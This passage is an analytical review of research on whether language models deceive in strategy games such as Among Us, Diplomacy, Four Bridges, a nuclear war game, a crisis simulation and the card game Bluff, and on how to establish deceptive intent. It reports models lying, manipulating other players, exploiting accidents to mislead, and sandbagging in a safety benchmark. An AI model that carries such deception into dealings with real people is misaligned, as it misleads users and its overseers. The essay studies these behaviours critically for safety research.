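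An impostor can succeed by confusing the group, but a crewmate who correctly identifies the impostor must still persuade enough other players to vote the same way. Crewmates' results therefore depend on both detection and persuasion. A more direct test of detection would be to ask each player, before every vote, how likely it thinks each of the others is to be an impostor.

Milkowski and Weninger studied the impostors' language in 1,100 games in which Llama 3.2, an older model, played every role. Impostors won more often than crewmates. When they deceived, they mostly equivocated, giving vague or hedged answers that they could later defend, and rarely told outright lies. Starace and colleagues similarly found that most successful deceptions in their role-playing game relied on misdirection.

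Impostors talked more deceptively under pressure, but this wasn't reliably linked to winning. Vague statements are safe because no witness can contradict them, but they also do little to direct suspicion at anyone else, which may be why they didn't help. The amount of talking also made almost no difference to the result. Crews won more often when they ejected more players, partly because ejecting every impostor wins the game.

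Text versions of Among Us also leave out deception through movement. *Lies We Can See* (2026) introduces a version in Minecraft, where models not only talk but also see images, walk around, carry out missions and attack each other. An impostor can therefore mislead others by what it does in front of them.

Werewolf is a similar game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Game Arena's Werewolf ranking. Kelly credits them with noticing when players' votes didn't match their statements. But the public ranking combines both roles in one rating, so it doesn't show whether the models were better as werewolves or as villagers. The two models also led the chess ranking, and chess involves no deception, so general reasoning ability may explain much of their success in Werewolf.

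People are not necessarily good at detecting lies either. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' Diplomacy games, people suspected 162 of the messages they received from other people and were right about only five. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three of the 45 lies. They also suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as other people's, although Cicero seemed to break fewer commitments. They may have been reacting to playing against a machine, which they had been told to expect and could usually recognise.

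### What the truth costs in Four Bridges

In Four Bridges, a simulation by the company Kradle, four hungry agents running on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms hold two apples each, and the fourth is deadly. An agent alone in a safe room gets both apples, and two agents in the same safe room get one each. If three or more enter the same room, they trample the apples and get nothing. Only one agent knows which room is deadly and could save the others by warning them. The others don't know that anyone has this information.

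Root.cz, a Czech technology site, gives the informed player's expected return as about 1.04 apples for telling everyone the truth, 1.27 for staying silent and 1.33 for lying. Simple calculations reproduce all three figures if the players who remain free to choose do so at random:

- **Truth.** The other three players choose among the three safe rooms. The informed player is alone with probability (2/3)³ and has one companion with probability 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)². The expected return is 28/27, or 1.04.
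- **Silence.** The other three choose among all four rooms. The same calculation with 3/4 and 1/4 gives 81/64, or 1.27.
- **Lying.** The informed player sends one player to the deadly room, and the other two choose among the safe rooms. The expected return is 4/3, or 1.33.

Most of the advantage of lying over telling the truth comes from keeping the secret. A player who stays silent earns 0.23 more apples than one who tells the truth, and a player who lies earns only 0.07 more than that. When a player stays silent, each of the other players has a one in four chance of dying.

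The lie also has to be believable. Suppose the informed player tells two players the truth and lies to the third, who either believes the lie or works out the truth. In the second case, everyone avoids the deadly room and the liar expects 1.04 apples. Lying is then better than staying silent only if the third player believes the lie at least 77% of the time.

The three figures also leave out what honest players could achieve by coordinating. If the informed player told everyone the truth and the group divided up the rooms, two players could have a room each while the other two shared. The four would collect all six apples, an average of 1.5 each, and nobody would gain by switching. If the places were drawn by lot, the informed player would therefore get more on average by being honest than by telling the lie in the calculation above. A player who could persuade everyone that a safe room was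 deadly would do better still, because it could enter that room alone and take both apples.

According to Root.cz, Claude Sonnet lied the most in the original study, and Claude Fable, which joined later tests, was the most manipulative model. GPT also often manipulated others. Gemini lied 54% of the time and otherwise told the whole truth, while Grok was the most truthful. These results show how willing the models were to lie, but Root.cz doesn't report how often the other players believed the lies or how many apples the liars gained.

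### What losing players' boasts can show

The war game in *Age of LLM* (Ricci, June 2026) has only two players, but its results illustrate a problem that affects research on bluffing in any game. Fifteen models played 54 matches on a small map where each side could see only part of the board. A player that has found the enemy base can destroy it with a nuclear weapon, which requires a finished silo and 25 units of uranium. Neither side can see how much uranium the other has.

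The models rarely mentioned their preparations. When they built a silo, they mentioned anything nuclear in only 14% of cases, and in 36% they sent a calm message, often about their economy. When they built tanks, they announced it in 41% of turns. The difference looks like feigned restraint, though Ricci acknowledges that a model may have forgotten to mention the silo.

In the last four turns, 47 of the 168 messages from eventual losers (28%) contained a threat or boast, as did 46 of the 168 from eventual winners (27%). Ricci calls the losers' threats and boasts "genuine emergent deception".

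These counts come from a list of keywords that includes "launch", "bomb" and "you will", so they don't establish that a message was false. Winners openly announced about 22 of their 46 nuclear launches, and the list probably counted many of these true announcements as threats. A loser's boast could also be sincere, because in most matches the loser had no way to detect an incoming nuclear strike, so its position may have looked like a winning one.

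Even if every boast by a loser had been a bluff, the 28% figure couldn't show whether bluffing works. A player whose bluff succeeds may escape defeat, and its messages are then not counted with the losers' messages. Suppose 200 players are in losing positions and half of them bluff. If 40 of the bluffers and 10 of the others escape defeat, then 60 bluffers and 90 others lose. Bluffers make up 40% of the losers, although bluffing quadrupled a player's chance of escape. They would also make up 40% of the losers if 40% of the players had bluffed and bluffing had no effect.

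Comparing losers with winners doesn't solve the problem, because winners often threaten from a position of strength. A useful comparison would take players in equally bad positions and follow those who bluffed and those who didn't to the end of the game. Better still, researchers could replay the same position many times with and without the bluff, as Duffy and colleagues did with single turns of Diplomacy.

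Ricci's count of boasts also leaves out the four matches that ended in a peace agreement or an accepted ultimatum, the matches where words most clearly affected the result. In one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium and a working silo, and offered peace. DeepSeek had only 24 units, one too few to launch. GLM, which had 11, replied that the threat was credible and accepted a draw.

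DeepSeek's claim was false, whether through deceit or a counting error, but GLM treated it as true and changed its decision. The claim probably kept DeepSeek from winning, which would have earned it three points instead of the one for a draw. DeepSeek had already found GLM's base, and one more turn of mining would probably have given it enough uranium to launch.

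## Whether the models mean to deceive

DeepSeek won a draw by claiming to have enough uranium for a launch when it was one unit short. The result of the game can't show whether DeepSeek lied or miscounted. To argue that a model meant to deceive, a researcher has to establish three things:

1. The model announced one thing and did another, or said something false.
2. Its private reasoning named misleading the opponent as the aim.
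3. That reasoning shaped the move.

"Meant to" has the behavioural sense of Ward's definition here, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a model has conscious plans. It does need all three parts, because a false announcement alone could be a mistake, and private reasoning that didn't influence the move would only describe a choice the model would have made anyway.

Payne's crisis game contains many possible examples of intentional deception. In one private assessment, a model wrote that "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit".

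### When a gap is not a lie

An honest player can announce one move and make another. It may change its mind, though this is unlikely in Payne's game, where a model chooses its signal and action in the same step. It may also misjudge how severe the moves are. Payne's models couldn't see the ladder's numbers, so one that announced Nuclear Posturing (175) and chose a Nuclear Demonstration (250) may have thought the two were about equally severe. Payne would still count this as a mismatch.

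A model's announcement and its move can also disagree without any plan if the program asks for them in separate prompts, because the model keeps only the text that the program sends back to it between requests. Kingston and colleagues saw something similar when they asked small models for a move in one prompt and a belief in another.

Careless errors should roughly cancel out, however, and the gaps between signals and actions in Payne's tournament did not. On average, Claude's actions were 27 points above its signals, while GPT-5.2's were 8 points below. Accidents may explain part of Claude's gap, because they could only raise an action. If a typical accident added 150 points, the 46 accidents would have raised the average gap across all players by about 10 points. So Claude probably did tend to go further than it announced, but that doesn't show it wanted to mislead anyone.

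### Whether the prompt asked for deception

Payne writes that the models "spontaneously attempt deception" and that their abilities emerged without explicit instruction. No prompt seems to have instructed a model to lie, but several features of the game encouraged deception.

The format most obviously invited deception, because it required each model to announce a move and choose its action separately on every turn. Each model also had to assess how well its opponent could judge its credibility. The prompts listed the opponent's worst surprises under a heading that called them "significant past deceptions". Even a model that had never considered sending a false signal would have learned from these prompts that doing so was part of the game.

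The leaders' descriptions may also have influenced the models' behavior. State Alpha's president is cautious and deliberative. State Beta's premier is unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, and is known for keeping adversaries guessing. Some of the reasoning Payne quotes repeats these descriptions. Claude once justified pressing an attack by citing its "cunning and pragmatic nature", and both adjectives come from the premier's profile. In another note, a player planned to exploit its "unpredictable reputation" on turn 1, when its only reputation came from the prompt. Payne presents this note as an example of Gemini's thinking, but his footnote traces it to a game between two copies of Claude.

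Payne anticipates part of this objection. He had each model play both states because critics might say that the Cold War setting led the models to imitate history. If the role had determined a model's behaviour, that behaviour should have changed when the model switched sides. He reports that each model kept its distinctive pattern on both sides, and that three models with identical briefings behaved very differently.

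This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the cunning premier caused the deception. Another of Payne's results supports it. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns and Claude on 14%, but GPT-5.2 never did, although it also played the premier. Payne reports his figures on signals and actions by model and by level of escalation but not by side, so checking how closely the patterns held would require the game records he has published.

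The reply doesn't address the format, because both states had separate fields for signals and actions in every game. Even if those fields caused every gap between signals and actions in the tournament, Claude could still have exceeded its signals and GPT-5.2 could still have fallen short of its own, with both patterns persisting on both sides. Differences between the models show that they responded differently to the same format, but not what they would have done without it.

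The accidents provide better evidence of unprompted deception. After one accidental escalation, Gemini wrote that its opponent probably now thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would "leverage this 'madman' perception". Claude noted that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment. Both plans required the model only to stay silent about an accident it could have disclosed, not to announce anything false.

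The prompting objection weakens the claim that the deception was "spontaneous" more than the claim that it was intended. A poker player who has read that bluffing is allowed still means to bluff. But prompting matters a great deal when measuring how inclined a model is to deceive. Researchers could test this by rerunning the crisis game with neutral leaders, a single field for the action, an optional public statement and a record that doesn't mention deception. If the models still made false announcements, it would be fair to call the deception spontaneous.

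### Whether the reasoning influenced the move

A model can write a convincing explanation for a choice that had some other cause. Payne designed his game to reduce this problem. Before asking each model for a decision, the program gave it back its own written assessment and forecast, word for word, so this reasoning could have influenced the move.

The private rationale for the move is weaker evidence. Payne lists it after the choice of action, and if the models wrote their answers in that order, the rationale came too late to affect the choice. The models also had to write a "consistency statement" reconciling the action with the forecast of the opponent's move, but they didn't have to explain in it why the action differed from the announcement.

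Payne offers three reasons to think that the models' reasoning guided their moves. Claude forecast best and won most often, its stated refusal to go beyond strategic threats matched its behaviour, and the gaps between signals and actions followed systematic patterns. But one underlying tendency could have produced both the reasoning and the moves. A model that would never launch an all-out nuclear war would probably also write arguments against launching one. Payne also gives a counterexample, in which GPT-5.2, in games without a deadline, described its worsening position accurately but held back anyway.

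A stronger test would interrupt the reasoning at different points and see whether the move changes.

### Locating the decision in the card game Bluff

Merrill and Srivastava ran this kind of test on four reasoning models: three versions of R1-Distill, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The models played a two-player version of Bluff, in which the first player to get rid of all her cards wins. On each turn, a player lays any number of cards face down and claims they are all of the rank set by the rules for that turn. The opponent then passes or challenges. If a challenged claim is false, the player who made it picks up the pile; otherwise, the challenger does.

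In one example, a player holds two fours, a seven, a nine and a jack, and the required rank is five. Any card she plays would make her claim false. But the rules allow her to play no cards, which counts as honest, so she never has to lie.

Checking a claim against the cards shows whether it is false, but not whether the model meant to deceive. The model picks cards by their position in its hand, so it could make a false claim by accident if it miscounts. The prompt also describes plays as honest or "lying", which introduces the idea of lying without recommending it.

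The number of cards played could be better evidence. If the player with no fives knew that her opponent would pass, she should play all five cards and win at once. If she plays only one or two, she may be trying to make the claim believable. Under Ward's definition, this would be a sign of intent, because she would have played differently if she had known her opponent would pass.

To find where a model settled on a false claim, the researchers divided its reasoning into sentences and estimated how likely a false claim was after each one. Their method works as follows:

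1. Keep the reasoning up to a certain sentence and delete the rest.
2. Have the model continue from there 50 times.
3. Count the share of continuations that end in a false claim.
4. Repeat this at other sentences, concentrating on the part where the share rises most.

Suppose 15 of the 50 continuations starting just before a sentence end in a false claim (30%), compared with 40 of the 50 starting just after it (80%). The researchers call any jump of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring sentences a "commitment juncture". With 50 continuations at each point, the standard error of the difference is at most about 10 points, so 30 points is a cautious threshold.

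Across all five settings, the researchers collected 100,000 pieces of reasoning and tested about 1.46 million points within them. They selected the pieces so that half would be deceptive, which means the collection doesn't show how often the models lie. The table gives the results for Bluff.

| Model | Deceptive reasoning with a sharp turn towards lying | Average position of the turn | Honest reasoning with a sharp turn towards honesty |
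|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 39% | 73% of the way through | 13% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 44% | 67% | 19% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26% | 63% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 55% | 49% |

In some cases, restarting the model from just after a certain point in its written reasoning led to far more false claims than restarting it from just before that point. The model had therefore not settled on the false claim from the start, and the written reasoning was part of how it reached its choice.

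Most of the deceptive reasoning in Bluff contained no such turn, however. The probability of a false claim may have risen in smaller steps, which were common in the data, or it may have been high from the beginning, in which case the reasoning made little difference. These explanations have opposite implications for intent, and the share of false claims before the first sentence of reasoning would help to tell them apart.

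Human readers could usually recognise the turn. In a test with 100 examples, a majority of readers correctly predicted deception in 26% of cases when the text stopped just before the turning sentence, and in 79% when it included that sentence. In another test, readers looked for the point where the decision became clear, and chose "no clear decision yet" about a third of the time. When a majority settled on a sentence, it matched the automatic method's choice in 97% of cases.

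The turning sentence can state a decision without giving the reason for it. In one Bluff example, the model wrote that "waiting longer before revealing may be beneficial". The next sentence was the turn, and it began, "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is". This shows where the model made its choice, but it doesn't show that the model lied because it expected to be believed. Researchers could test for that reason by replacing the model's remarks about what its opponent would believe, leaving the rest of the reasoning unchanged and running the continuations again. Merrill and Srivastava say that their labels track deceptive actions and not intent.

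### Weaker evidence of intent

Poker Arena's language-model judge classified all six of Grok's bluffs as intentional, but those classifications don't show whether Grok would still have bet if its written reasoning had been different.

The So Long Sucker experiment's developer reports 107 mismatches between Gemini's private reasoning and its public messages. These are more informative than a judge's opinion of a bet, because forgetfulness is unlikely to explain why a model would privately plan to keep another player's chips while publicly promising to return them. But if the private note and the message were written at different times, the model could have changed its plan in between. Counting mismatches also doesn't show that the private plan caused the later betrayal. Resampling from just before and just after the private note, as in the Bluff study, would help to test whether it did.

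### Tests that call for a bluff

If a researcher orders a model to bluff, the result shows whether the model can bluff and whether it obeys, but not how often it would bluff if left to choose. Some safety tests fall between giving the model an order and leaving it a free choice.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on seven kinds of social deception and manipulation, using 140 newly written cases, about 20 for each kind. In the bluffing cases, the model is in a weak position and can fake an advantage to get what it wants. Another language model judges whether it does. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 25% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 75%. Seventeen of the 22 models bluffed in at least 85% of cases, and five bluffed in all of them.

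Tong and colleagues conclude that models tend to depart from the truth spontaneously in strategic settings. But they describe the bluffing cases as "induced scenarios" and report the results as attack success rates, which measure how often an attempt to provoke unwanted behaviour works. The more strongly a scenario pushes a model towards bluffing, the weaker a high score is as evidence of the model's own inclination to bluff. A low score is also ambiguous, since the model may be unable to bluff or may decline to.

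Grok 4 bluffed in 95% of these cases, but it made only six bluffs in 1,000 hands in Poker Arena, where it could choose when to bluff. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Poker Arena defined a bluff more narrowly and good players don't bluff on most hands. Still, nobody could have predicted from Grok's score on the induced test that it would bluff so rarely in poker.

With about 20 cases per model, the scores are also imprecise. Claude Haiku 4.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, though even 49% is well below most other models' scores.

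### Whether bluffing in games predicts dishonesty elsewhere

People who bluff at poker don't usually cheat their friends, because they know that bluffing is acceptable in the game but not in a friendship. A language model might draw the same distinction. If it does, we can infer little from how often it bluffs in poker about whether it will tell a user the truth. Removing its ability to bluff would also make it worse at poker, which is a legitimate task.

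The opposing argument is that the model has to infer from the text it is given whether deception is acceptable, and it may infer wrongly. Salary negotiations and sales resemble games in that each side has private information and something to gain. A model that has learned to work out what an opponent will believe can use the same skill there. Training that rewards successful bluffs might also make a model more likely to deceive outside games.

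*ForesightSafety Bench* allows a rough check on intent, because Tong and colleagues scored 22 models for both bluffing and deception. The deception score measured whether a model favoured a biased position over the facts it had, or said something under pressure that contradicted what it said without pressure. Models that bluffed more also tended to score higher for deception, with a correlation of about 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of this comes from the low scores of the three Claude models, and without them the correlation is about 0.48.

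This is some support for a link, but both tests put pressure on the model, so the scores may partly reflect how easily each model gives in to a prompt. Other kinds of dishonesty don't follow the same pattern. Kimi K2 bluffed in every case but sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) in only 5% of the cases that tested for it. Models that bluffed more were, if anything, slightly less likely to repeat a user's false claims.

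Merrill and Srivastava looked for a link inside the models. They first trained a program to predict sharp turns towards deception in four of their settings and tested it on the fifth. The other settings were a guide leading someone through a maze, a financial adviser, a used-car seller and a job candidate discussing an offer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the words alone scored 0.47 to 0.54, while predictions from the models' internal activity scored 0.70 to 0.76. The turns therefore had something in common that didn't appear in the wording.

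The researchers then used Bluff to pick out between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on. Just before the reasoning turned deceptive, they copied the activity of these heads from an honest continuation into the deceptive one. In the four settings other than Bluff, this made each word of the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely, depending on the model. Changing randomly chosen heads usually had an effect of less than 15%.

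The copied activity came from an honest continuation of the same reasoning, so it may have carried information about a particular alternative, such as disclosing an oil leak. The heads might therefore help the model settle on any choice, honest or not. Merrill and Srivastava leave open whether models commit to wrong answers or unsafe plans through the same mechanism.

Another of their experiments partly avoids this problem. They calculated the average difference between honest and deceptive activity in Bluff and added it to one model, R1-Distill Qwen-7B, while it wrote its next 50 tokens (words or parts of words). This average contained no information about the choice the model faced. Deception fell in all five settings, from 63% to 52% on average. The effect is modest, and the test used only ten starting points in each setting, but the result suggests that lying in the card game has something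 in common with misleading a customer.

Even so, all of these settings give the model a role with a reason to deceive. The adviser's prompt describes it as self-interested and instructs it to maximise its commissions, and the car seller chooses between options labelled "disclose" and "conceal". In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, including ordinary mistakes. The results connect bluffing with deception in other such roles, but they don't show that a model that bluffs at cards will lie to someone who simply asks it a question.

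A direct experiment would be to train one copy of a model on poker and another on chess, which has no hidden information, and then compare how honestly they answer ordinary questions. If the poker copy became less honest than the chess copy, learning to bluff would be the likely cause.
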